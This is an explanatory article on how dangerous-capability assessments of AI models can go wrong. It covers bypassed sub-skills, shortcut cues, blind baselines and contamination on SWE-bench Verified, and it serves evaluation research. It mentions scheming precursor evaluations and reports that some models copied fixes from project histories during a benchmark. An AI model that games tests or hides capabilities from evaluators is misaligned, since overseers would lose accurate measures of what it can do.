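# How AI models solve hard tasks without the sub-skills evaluators expected

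## The inference from a missing sub-skill to a missing capability

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or carrying out AI research with little human involvement. These tests are called dangerous-capability assessments. The results influence whether a company releases a model, what safeguards it adds, and how heavily it guards the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

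Evaluators can rarely test the capabilities that worry them directly. A direct test of whether a model can help make a bioweapon, for example, would require someone to make one. Evaluators instead test parts of the task, and if the model fails a part that seems necessary, they conclude that it can't do the whole task. This conclusion is often correct, but models have also solved hard tasks without an ability that evaluators thought was essential, by recalling a solution, running a program, or making many attempts and keeping the one that worked.

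### From a threat to a test

An assessment starts with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, by what means, and to what. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how to argue that a system is too weak at hacking to be dangerous, gives the example of a person without technical training who finds and exploits weaknesses in critical national infrastructure with an AI system's help.

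Evaluators then break the threat into steps, identify the skills each step requires, and design tests for those skills. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through an example in which an imaginary official worries that software developers employed at critical infrastructure might use AI to attack it from inside. These developers can already program and know the site, so the evaluators drop general programming and outside reconnaissance from the list of skills to test. They keep "lateral movement", which means getting from one machine to others on the same network while still being able to run malicious code. Then they set a threshold, roughly that standard security software would probably miss the intrusion, and build tests around it.

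*Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe enough to deploy, gives a shorter example. A power-seeking AI system might earn money and copy itself across the internet. *Safety Cases* suggests testing whether the system can use a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. This is a proxy task, which is safe to run and chosen so that a model that fails it could not carry out the strategy. It measures a sub-skill, a component ability that evaluators assume the harder task requires.

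The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on practice among leading developers, sorts assessments into three types. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that evaluators have already examined. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions than a model that its developer judged safe to release, evaluators conclude that the new model is safe to release too. A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific ability whose absence, experts think, keeps an actor from causing severe harm. If experts believe that novices would fail at a biological attack because they lack laboratory skill, evaluators test whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory protocols. A threat simulation assessment simulates a large part of the scenario from end to end. For instance, novices attempt a safe version of the core steps, some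 with the model and some without, and evaluators compare how often each group succeeds.

The three methods differ greatly in the time and resources they require. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a relative assessment takes days and a bottleneck assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, while simulations are "extremely resource intensive" and may not be feasible for every model. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, which proposes simple stand-in tests, says that long realistic tasks may be the best guide to general performance but take a lot of resources to create, run and compare with human results. Developers therefore tend to start with a relative assessment, look for bottlenecks if the comparison is inconclusive, and run simulations when no bottleneck remains. This order is loose, and developers often mix methods. Anthropic's 2026 report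 on its model Claude Mythos Preview, for example, lists automated biology tests alongside expert red teaming and trials of how much the model helps people.

A bottleneck assessment takes fewer resources than a simulation, but it has to assume that a particular skill is a bottleneck, meaning that the task can't be done without it. A simulation can show low risk without that assumption.

### The argument in three lines

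Written out, the reasoning behind a reassuring bottleneck assessment is this:

1. Capability C requires sub-skill S.
2. The model lacks S.
3. So the model lacks C.

This is the rule-out inference. It is valid because if the first two lines are true, the third must be true, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. One missing skill is enough. A model that could manage nine steps of an attack but not the tenth would still fail, provided that the tenth is unavoidable. Doubts about the two premises add up, however. An evaluator who is 90% sure of each can conclude from this argument alone only that the conclusion is at least 80% likely.

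A club needs a treasurer who can spread a yearly budget of £7,644 over 52 weeks. The committee assumes this takes long division, so it asks a candidate to do a page of long division by hand. She fails, and the committee concludes that she cannot do the budget. At home she does it with a calculator and gets £147 a week. The committee was right about premise 2, that she cannot do long division, but wrong about premise 1, that the job requires it. The job requires only the answer to a division, and long division is one of several ways to get it. Her calculator is a bypass, a way of completing the harder task without using the assumed sub-skill.

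In another version of the story, she learned long division at school and can still do it, but the committee read the sums aloud and didn't let her write anything down. Premise 2 is now false, and the test was at fault. The committee failed at what AI testers call elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, training or repeated attempts to bring out what a model can do. Poor elicitation makes a model seem to lack a skill it has.

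Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, say developers should state and defend both conditions. The first is that a model must be able to do the proxy task in order to do the dangerous one, so a path nobody anticipated invalidates the safety argument. The second is that evaluators must draw out the model's full ability, or they will get false negatives. Barnett and Thiergart think the first condition may be defensible for human misuse, if evaluators understand the threat as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to defend it for AI systems acting on their own, because such systems may exploit openings in ways no human would.

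Premise 2 has also failed in practice. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute over sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. One group of researchers had found that people were better than language models at matching subjects to verbs across the nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on deeper nesting than the people had faced. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length survey, concludes more generally that a single test does not prove that a model has or lacks a capacity.

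As a partial remedy, *Safety Cases* recommends training the model on human demonstrations of the proxy task and checking whether it still fails. The paper notes that a model that still fails might be able to do the task using a strategy the demonstrations do not contain.

A tool can count against either premise, depending on how the sub-skill is defined. If the committee had defined it as "can divide 7,644 by 52", the calculator would have counted against premise 2. An assessment therefore has to specify whether "the model" means the network alone or the network with a web browser and a place to run code. It also matters which premise is wrong, because better elicitation can correct a mistake about premise 2 but not one about premise 1. In the latter case, the model may truly lack the skill, and more careful testing would only confirm that.

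Developers still conclude that their models lack particular dangerous capabilities, but less confidently than before. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. In 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the same verdict on the next version, notes that the case depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations.

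### Where the first premise comes from

Evaluators rely on human history, and on experts who know it, to work out what an AI-run catastrophe would require, because there is no long history of such catastrophes to learn from. The Frontier Model Forum says domain experts identify bottlenecks by analyzing historical precedent, and it lists wrongly specified bottlenecks among the method's limits.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind describe the procedure in unusual detail in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They split cyberattacks into phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and drew up seven typical chains of attack after studying more than 12,000 cases in which attackers had tried to use AI. They then used records of past breaches and experts' estimates of the relative cost of each phase in historical attacks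 to identify bottlenecks, which they define as phases that present an attacker with significant hurdles in time, effort or knowledge. Their tests measure how far AI reduces those hurdles. This is a weaker and safer claim than premise 1, because it requires only that a phase was difficult for human attackers in the past. The rule-out inference depends on a guess that every future attacker must go through that phase.

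Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, make the stronger claim by defining precursory capabilities as "but for" skills, without which a certain action is impossible. In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault needs to be a locksmith, which requires precision, familiarity with tools and excellent hand-eye coordination. These skills describe a safecracker reasonably well, but a thief who bribes a clerk for the combination can empty the vault without them.

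Models can also have advanced skills without the basic ones that those skills rest on in people. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested people and models on 85 visual problems, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved nine problems, and Claude Fable 5 solved three, although it is strong at programming and reasoning. An evaluator would not expect good software from a person who could not count the regions in a picture, but would be wrong to judge Claude Fable 5 the same way.

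How hard a task is for people still gives some indication of how hard it is for models. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) compared how long computer tasks take people with how well agents do on them, where an agent is a model run in a loop in which it can use tools and act on the results. Of the tasks that take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were also hard for agents. But of the tasks that people finish within half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. Evaluators pick "basic" sub-skills from among the tasks that people find easy. Both studies show that a skill being easy for people is poor evidence that a model needs it before it can do harder tasks. Neither study shows a model bypassing a missing skill, since neither checked whether a model could finish a harder task that seems to need the skill it lacked.

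Millière and Rathkopf would treat human abilities as a starting point for investigation, not as necessary conditions. In their example, a network that has learned a general method of addition is competent at addition even if no human adds that way. They think what matters is how general and flexible the method is. Evaluators can apply the same advice to premise 1 by asking whether a requirement comes from the task or from the people who have done it so far. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material whoever builds it, but the need for a particular expert's skill is much less certain. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found a developer's published argument inadequate on this point, citing past disasters as counterexamples to the assumption that severe harm requires a certain skill.

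### Precursor tasks

Evaluators also use the first premise to forecast. A precursor task is an easier task that they expect a model to pass before the dangerous capability appears, so a pass serves as a warning. Barnett and Thiergart describe a procedure in which evaluators imagine the threats future systems could pose, choose abilities that should appear before those threats do, and test for those abilities. If a model passes, the developer stops development or deployment until it has taken sufficient precautions.

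This requires more than premise 1. The precursor has to be necessary, and it also has to appear long enough before the dangerous capability for somebody to test for it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes several ways the plan could fail. The interval may be shorter than the time between scheduled tests. The precursor and the dangerous capability may appear together because a third factor produces both. Or the dangerous capability may appear while the precursor is still missing, in which case the model would have bypassed the precursor and would still fail every warning test. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* provides some evidence for this worry, reporting disappointing results from a check of the organisation's own warning tests.

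### Routes around a sub-skill

Models get around sub-skills in several ways:

- Statistical cues: the model follows a shortcut, a decision rule that fits the test data through a cue unrelated to the intended skill.
- Remembered solutions: the test questions or their solutions were in the training data, a fault known as training contamination.
- Answers found during the test: an agent comes across the question or its answer online, which is search-time contamination.
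- Code execution: the model writes a program and lets the computer do the arithmetic or the logic.
- Specialist tools: software or equipment supplies knowledge that a human expert would carry in the head.
- Many attempts and a verifier: a procedure that checks candidate answers, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, picks a rare success out of a heap of failures.

Some bypasses are test-only, meaning that they earn the score but would not achieve the real task that the test stands for. A usable bypass also works on the real task, for the actor the assessment is concerned with. Test-only bypasses make a model look more capable than it is. If evaluators block a usable bypass or never think of it, the model looks safer than it is, which is the worse mistake for an assessment meant to prevent harm.

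Whether a route is a test-only bypass can depend on what the evaluators want to measure. Gekker and colleagues describe a test in which a model must exploit a flaw in a piece of code to obtain hidden text. The model might recall the solution from training or look the flaw up online. Looking it up is a test-only bypass if the evaluators want to know whether the model can discover new flaws, but it would also work outside the test if they want to know whether the model can break into systems whose owners have not fixed old flaws. Cutting off internet access would make the test cleaner but less realistic, because real attackers have it.

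Three questions help to tell the kinds of route apart. The first is whether the route exists outside the test. A search engine or a calculator does, but an answer key left on the test machine does not.

Even when a route to a capability exists, the relevant actor may not be able to use it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pictures each actor on a ladder that already has some rungs, such as money, materials, expertise or access, with AI supplying some of the missing ones. In one of its examples, from August 2026, researchers used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then synthesised and tested nearly 300 of them and recovered 16 that worked. A well-equipped laboratory can take this route, but a novice cannot, because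 it also required expert researchers, specially tuned models, DNA synthesis and a long round of laboratory screening.

It also matters whether the method still works when the details of the real task change. If the treasurer had only memorised that 7,644 divided by 52 is 147, she would have passed any test that used those numbers, but she could not have done the calculation the following year, when the budget changed. Her calculator would work for any budget the club set.

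## Statistical cues that stand in for the intended skill

In the early twentieth century a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to read, spell, add and recognise musical notes, tapping out his answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that, with number cards, Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time when nobody present did. To test addition, Hans's owner whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, compared with 29 of 31 when the two men knew the total.

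Pfungst then put large blinders on the horse. Hans answered correctly in 89% of trials when he could see the questioner and in 6% when he could not. Pfungst found the signal by watching the owner. People leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they raised their heads a little without meaning to, and he stopped. Earlier testers had missed this because they blocked the horse's view badly. Hans could sometimes see over smaller blinders, and Pfungst suspected that this explained a newspaper report that Hans still answered correctly with blinders on.

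*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes how machine-learning researchers now use the name of the horse Clever Hans for models that succeed through unintended cues. Such a model can pass a test of a sub-skill it lacks. It can also use these cues to pass a test of the harder task, and so appear to have solved that task without the sub-skill.

### Rules that fit the data

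*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that work on test data like the training data but fail when the data differ in some systematic way. In the paper's demonstration, a small neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training pictures sat in the top right or bottom left corner, and every moon in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. A test set with the same layout can't show which rule the network has learned, because all three give the right answers. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes to other corners, the network did no better than guessing. It had learned position, and nothing in the training pictures distinguished that rule from the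 intended one, shape.

Real datasets contain similar accidents. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a standard set of photographs in which about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag in one corner. An older type of image classifier, which was not a neural network, relied on the tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained on the same photographs attended to the horse and rider, but it recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding the researchers had added because the network accepted only square images. The researchers missed this when they looked through the network's decisions by hand, and found it only with software that sorted the decisions into groups.

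### Removing the input

If a test is supposed to measure sight, evaluators can score the model on the full test, score it again with the same questions and instructions but no images, and compare the two scores. The score without images is the blind baseline.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 without images on six widely used visual benchmarks, three of them medical. The models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. This share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical ones towards the top.

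Lucky guesses inflate these percentages. One of the six benchmarks has 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 70% on such a test with images and guessed at random without them would still score about 50%, or 71% of its original accuracy. Luck explains much less on tests with five options, where random guessing scores only about 20%.

The models seldom pointed out that an image was missing. Asadi and colleagues also wrote 200 questions about images that did not exist, and on average the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks the researchers tried when they told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Evaluators who ask a model to guess may therefore get too low a baseline and overestimate how much the model relies on the images.

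A model can do well on questions about medical images without seeing the images. It may have met the questions in training, it may know enough medicine to guess from a written case history, or the wording of the question may give the answer away. To test how well a model could do using only patterns in the text, Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model that could not accept images on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On questions held back from training, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its developer had released the base model about nine months before the X-ray questions came out, so the base model is unlikely to have seen them.

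Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a similar check that the designers of a test can run before releasing it:

1. Remove the images and keep the text of the questions and answer options.
2. Divide the questions into five parts.
3. Train a text-only model on four parts, including the correct answers, and score it on the fifth.
4. Repeat until each part has been the fifth once, and average the scores.
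5. Subtract the score that the same model got before this training.

On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, training raised the score of a model that couldn't see the videos from 24.7 to 42.7. The gain shows how much a model can learn from regularities in the test's text. Brown and colleagues found several such regularities. More than half of the counting questions had the answer "2". In another benchmark's questions about which of two objects was closer, books were the closer object in 60 of 64 cases.

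An ordinary blind test can miss such patterns. Before training, the text model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on both VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and MMStar, a benchmark whose designers had tried to keep only questions that require vision. Training on each benchmark's text then added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar. By contrast, training on the text of MMMU, which draws heavily on academic knowledge, added almost nothing, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without images. Brown and colleagues attribute that score mostly to knowledge GPT-4o already had.

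These patterns can make ordinary training look like a gain in skill. Brown and colleagues gave a video model 10,000 practice questions built from the templates of VSI-Bench, a spatial reasoning benchmark, and its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1. Its score without video also rose, from 25.9 to 44.7, so the advantage from watching the video grew by only 1.6 points.

### Showing only the answer options

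Models can also answer some multiple-choice questions correctly from the options alone. To check for this, evaluators delete the question and ask several models to choose among the options. They then set aside the questions that all the models answer correctly and report scores on the rest.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) needed this check in *Deep Ignorance* because they were trying to build models that did not know about biological threats. They removed related text from the training data, then tested the resulting models mainly with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions that serve as a safe stand-in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons.

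Three existing models that saw only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%, compared with 25% for random guessing. All three answered correctly on 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected if they had guessed randomly and independently. One cue was length, since always picking the longest option scores 46%. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the score of at least one of the three models, because its reported training data ended before the test became public.

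O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions and called the remaining 868 WMDP-Bio Robust. Their model trained on unfiltered data scored 52.8% on the full test, 73.3% on the dropped questions and 43.2% on the rest. The two models trained on filtered data scored 40% and 41% on the full test. Always picking the longest option scores higher and requires no biology, so scoring above random guessing doesn't necessarily mean the filtered models knew much biology.

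The reduced set probably still contains some cues. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a version that never shows the model the options together. They computed the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice. The filtered models scored about 34% on the robust multiple-choice questions but only at chance in this version.

Even without cues, choosing an answer is easier than producing one. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) tried several ways to make a model forget hazardous facts. One method strongly prevented the model from recalling the answers but did not stop it from recognising them in a multiple-choice list. Someone planning an attack does not have four options that include the correct one, so recall is closer to the skill the assessment is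 meant to measure.

### Reversing the cue

Evaluators who suspect that a model relies on a particular cue can write two matching sets of questions, one in which the cue points to the right answer and one in which it points to a wrong answer. They check that people can answer both sets, then compare the model's scores. A model that doesn't use the cue should do about equally well on both, while one that depends on it will do well on the first set and worse than chance on the second.

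*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examines a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In the usual training data, when all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first, the answer was yes in 2,158 examples and no in 261. A model could therefore do well by checking for shared words, but this gives the wrong answer for a pair such as "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse".

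McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs. For half of them, the rule or a related one gave the wrong answer. They tested four models, including BERT, then one of the best language models available, which scored 84% on the standard test. All four models were almost always correct on the new pairs where the rule gave the right answer. Where it gave the wrong answer, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. When the subject and object had swapped places, BERT got every pair wrong. Online workers found the new sentences harder than the standard test, but their scores on the two halves were close, at 75% and 77%.

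The models were capable of the task despite their low scores. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, about 8% of its original size, most of the models did very well on the new test, though BERT still failed completely on some sentence types that the researchers had left out of the extra training. Earlier research had found that BERT could match subjects to verbs, so it probably had information about sentence structure that it did not use here. Anyone who took BERT's 0% as proof of a missing skill would have been relying on a test that elicited the skill poorly.

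### Comparing a score with a blind baseline

Suppose evaluators use MedXpertQA-MM, one of the benchmarks in *Mirage*, to measure how well GPT-5.1 interprets medical images. The benchmark has 2,000 questions with five options each. With images, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5%, or 1,310 correct answers, while random guessing would get about 400. This comparison makes it look as if the model got the additional 910 right because it can read medical images.

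When Asadi and colleagues left out the images, GPT-5.1 still answered 877 questions correctly. Including the images added 433 correct answers, less than half of the model's apparent advantage over guessing.

| Baseline | Correct at baseline | Correct with images | Gain | Gain as a share of questions missed at baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 400 | 1,310 | 910 | 57% |
| GPT-5.1 without images | 877 | 1,310 | 433 | 39% |

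The last column takes into account that a high baseline leaves less room to improve. GPT-5.1 missed 1,123 questions without images, and adding the images produced a net gain equal to 39% of that number.

The 433 is a net figure. Adding the images may have caused GPT-5.1 to miss some questions it had answered correctly without them and to correctly answer others it had missed. It may also have used an image to answer a question it could have answered from the text. So the comparison measures how much the images raised its score, but it is weak evidence of how often the model used them.

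A stricter approach, used by Asadi and colleagues, is to delete every question that any of three models answered correctly without images. This left 514 of the 2,000 questions, and GPT-5.1 scored 41.1% on them with images. But the deletions can make a model look worse than it is. They remove questions that models guessed correctly by luck, along with those that give away the answer, and they tend to leave questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. On a microscopy benchmark that also has five options, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues advise using these scores only to compare the models whose answers determined which questions were deleted.

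### Shortcuts mostly produce false passes

If a model fails a sub-skill test that contains helpful cues, the cues do not explain the failure, so they do not weaken the second premise of the rule-out inference. The exception is a test in which familiar cues point to the wrong answer, as they did for BERT.

A model that passes a precursor test may have the skill that was meant to serve as a warning, or it may have found a pattern in the questions. If it only found a pattern, the warning is false, and the developer may pay for safeguards it did not need and may take the next warning less seriously.

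Evaluators can also make the more dangerous mistake of clearing a model that has improved. In a relative capability assessment, the old and new models may score about the same if the old one earned much of its score from cues and the new one has more of the actual skill. Asadi and colleagues removed the questions that models could answer blind, and the ranking of the three models changed on two of three benchmarks.

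A shortcut on a test of the harder task can also produce a false counterexample to the first premise. The text-only model that beat radiologists relied on patterns in the test's questions and answer options. An X-ray from a new patient comes without those patterns, so the model's score doesn't show that a system can interpret X-rays without being able to see.

### When a cue is legitimate knowledge

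Models sometimes answer questions about an image from real knowledge instead of the image. Doctors do something similar when they use a patient's age, history and symptoms to judge which diagnoses are likely, and they need this knowledge to do their job well. Asadi and colleagues offer this as one reason models get high scores without images in medicine, which they describe as "more statistics-dominated" than other subjects. Brown and colleagues distinguish statistical patterns in a test from knowledge such as the usual height of a refrigerator. They let the test's designers decide whether to keep questions that a model can answer from such knowledge.

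The results from *Deep Ignorance* suggest that surface cues and biological knowledge are hard to separate in practice. Removing biological text from the training data lowered scores by 17 to 24 points on the 405 questions that models could answer from the options alone, but by only about 9 points on the others. If those 405 questions depended purely on cues such as option length, the filtering should have made little difference. Some of them probably require biological knowledge to spot the plausible option. The drop on the other questions may also have been smaller because they were harder and the unfiltered model already scored lower on them.

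Disease frequencies, unlike the habit of making the correct option the longest, also hold outside the test. They are still a poor substitute for sight in a test of whether a model can see, because the patients who most need a scan include those whose condition is unusual for their age and history. The models in *Mirage* did not always follow these frequencies either. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that did not exist, it reported disease much more often than a normal result, and its frequent diagnoses included heart attacks and skin cancer.

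Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia from X-rays taken at several hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital each scan came from, for instance from a metal marker in the picture, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. This shortcut relied on accurate rates, which a doctor at one of the hospitals could reasonably have taken into account. But the classifier had learned little else about pneumonia, and it did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals outside its training data.

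## Solutions remembered from training data

A programmer fixing a bug in a large program usually reads a report of the problem, searches the code for the cause and works out a change. A model whose training data included the bug and its fix may be able to skip the search. Much of the evidence on this comes from SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024 and became a standard test of AI programming. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets a real bug report, called an issue, and the project's code from before the fix. It succeeds if its change passes tests it can't see. The projects and the developers' fixes are public, so the training data of a model trained on public code probably included many of them.

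### How a solution gets into a model

The simplest case is an exact copy of a test question in the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic test on which Olmo 3's developers had reported results. The developers have since corrected the error.

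Near-duplicates are more common and harder to detect. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a near-duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. One exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, requires a function that turns a list of lists into a single list, and the training data contained a function that does the same job by another method. The researchers found near-duplicates for every MBPP problem and for 76% of a set of programming-contest problems, although they searched only 1% of the data from the first and largest stage of training. Developers usually remove test questions from training data by looking for matching text, but none of the filters of this kind that the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of the near-duplicates.

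A model can also learn a test's template and fill in new values. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the half left out of training. Its score on a different set of detective puzzles stayed flat, though it was close to guessing on those, so an improvement was unlikely to show. Training on near-duplicates can also teach skills that carry over to other tests. After training on rewritten problems from MBPP, a programming test, the model's score on another programming test rose from 55% to 67%.

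### Verbatim and adapted recall

A model may reproduce the text of a solution (verbatim recall) or remember an idea or detail and adapt it to the current problem (adapted recall). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives examples of both. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the developers' fix with the exact line numbers. GPT-5.2 worked on a problem whose hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description never mentioned. It noted in its written reasoning that Django, the web framework involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, but it still had to write the code.

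It is hard to prove that a model adapted a solution it remembered. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing a model's fix with the original can mislead, because a model may work out a nearly identical fix from a detailed issue, and a model that remembers the idea may write it differently. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) found that some issues even contain the fix.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to grade recall by how specific it was. They revealed each SWE-bench Verified issue to a model piece by piece, without the code, and asked experts to look for details in the model's replies that the prompt had not supplied. For every model, the experts found such details on more than 65% of the problems. Sometimes these were only the names of the affected files, which a model familiar with the project might guess. On more than 18% of the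 problems, the details included lines of the fix or details of its tests.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the test, partly because models had seen solutions in training. To check for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 rounds, varying its approach. Each model reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the description on some problems. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in the strongest cases. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems the models recalled, so the exercise shows that contamination exists but not how much it raised scores.

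OpenAI's other reason was that the tests reject correct work. Software engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 cases, the tests required a detail that the description left open, such as the name of a new function. In another 26, they checked for features not mentioned in the description. One problem's description covered only one of the three issues that the original code change had fixed, but its tests covered all three.

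The faulty tests make contamination matter more. Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model with no memory of the fixes would be unlikely to score much above 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%. Near that limit, a model can gain more points by recalling details that the tests require but the description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, including the one that required `edit_only`.

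The tests also pass some incorrect fixes. The stricter tests in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) rejected about a fifth of the 11,041 fixes from leading agents that had passed the original tests. Epoch AI, a research group that had earlier judged the error rate relatively low, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the newer test's tasks were broken too. According to The Decoder, some models had also found fixes in the projects' stored histories during that test and copied them, rather than remembering them from training.

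### Detecting memory

Researchers can write new questions that resemble an old test and see whether a model does worse on them. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models a project's name and the text of an issue, but no code, and asked which file needed changing. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 named a correct file 76% of the time, and 70% of the time on issues that contained no file path or import statement that could reveal the answer. On comparable newer issues that the researchers collected from the same projects, it scored 50%.

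The researchers also took a file, deleted the functions that a fix had changed, and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They then broke the models' code into overlapping runs of five tokens, the small units of text that models process. With Claude 4 Opus, 34.9% of these runs matched the developers' version on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18.2% on the newer issues.

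This method depends on how well the new questions match the old ones. Since o3 could locate half of the newer issues, much of its 70% probably came from general familiarity with the projects and from clues in the wording. The remaining 20 points measure memory only if both sets are equally easy, and they may not be, because experts had removed vague problems from SWE-bench Verified. But o3 also scored 63% on original SWE-bench problems outside the Verified set, so this filtering probably explains only part of the gap.

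Questions dated after a model's training cutoff are safer, because the model can't have seen them. In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) asked two Claude models to name every file that a fix had changed, given only the issue. Claude 3.5 succeeded on 65% of SWE-bench Verified and on 12% of 50 issues from September 2025. When one correct file was enough, the figures were 73% and 34%. The success rate on SWE-bench Verified was thus about five times the rate on newer issues when every file was required, but only about twice when one was enough. This suggests that the newer fixes touched more files, which would make a complete list harder to produce with or without memory.

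A project newer than a model's training data can still contain older code. Wu, He and colleagues built a detector to tell which projects a model had trained on, and it sometimes flagged projects that were too recent to have been in the training data. In 90% of these cases, the false alarm occurred because the new project had copied code from older ones.

Another approach is to change how a problem looks while keeping the underlying task the same. Chen and colleagues disguised the SWE-bench projects by consistently renaming files, functions and classes, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issues, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. The solve rates of four models fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points, with the largest drop on 300 problems chosen because they showed the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused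 most of the decline, while rewording the issues made little difference.

However, renaming removes familiarity with the code as well as the memory of a fix. Even an experienced Django programmer would work more slowly if every familiar name had changed. To check whether the disguise made problems harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 issues created after the release of one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it. But a loss in proportion to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five problems, so the check is too small to settle the question.

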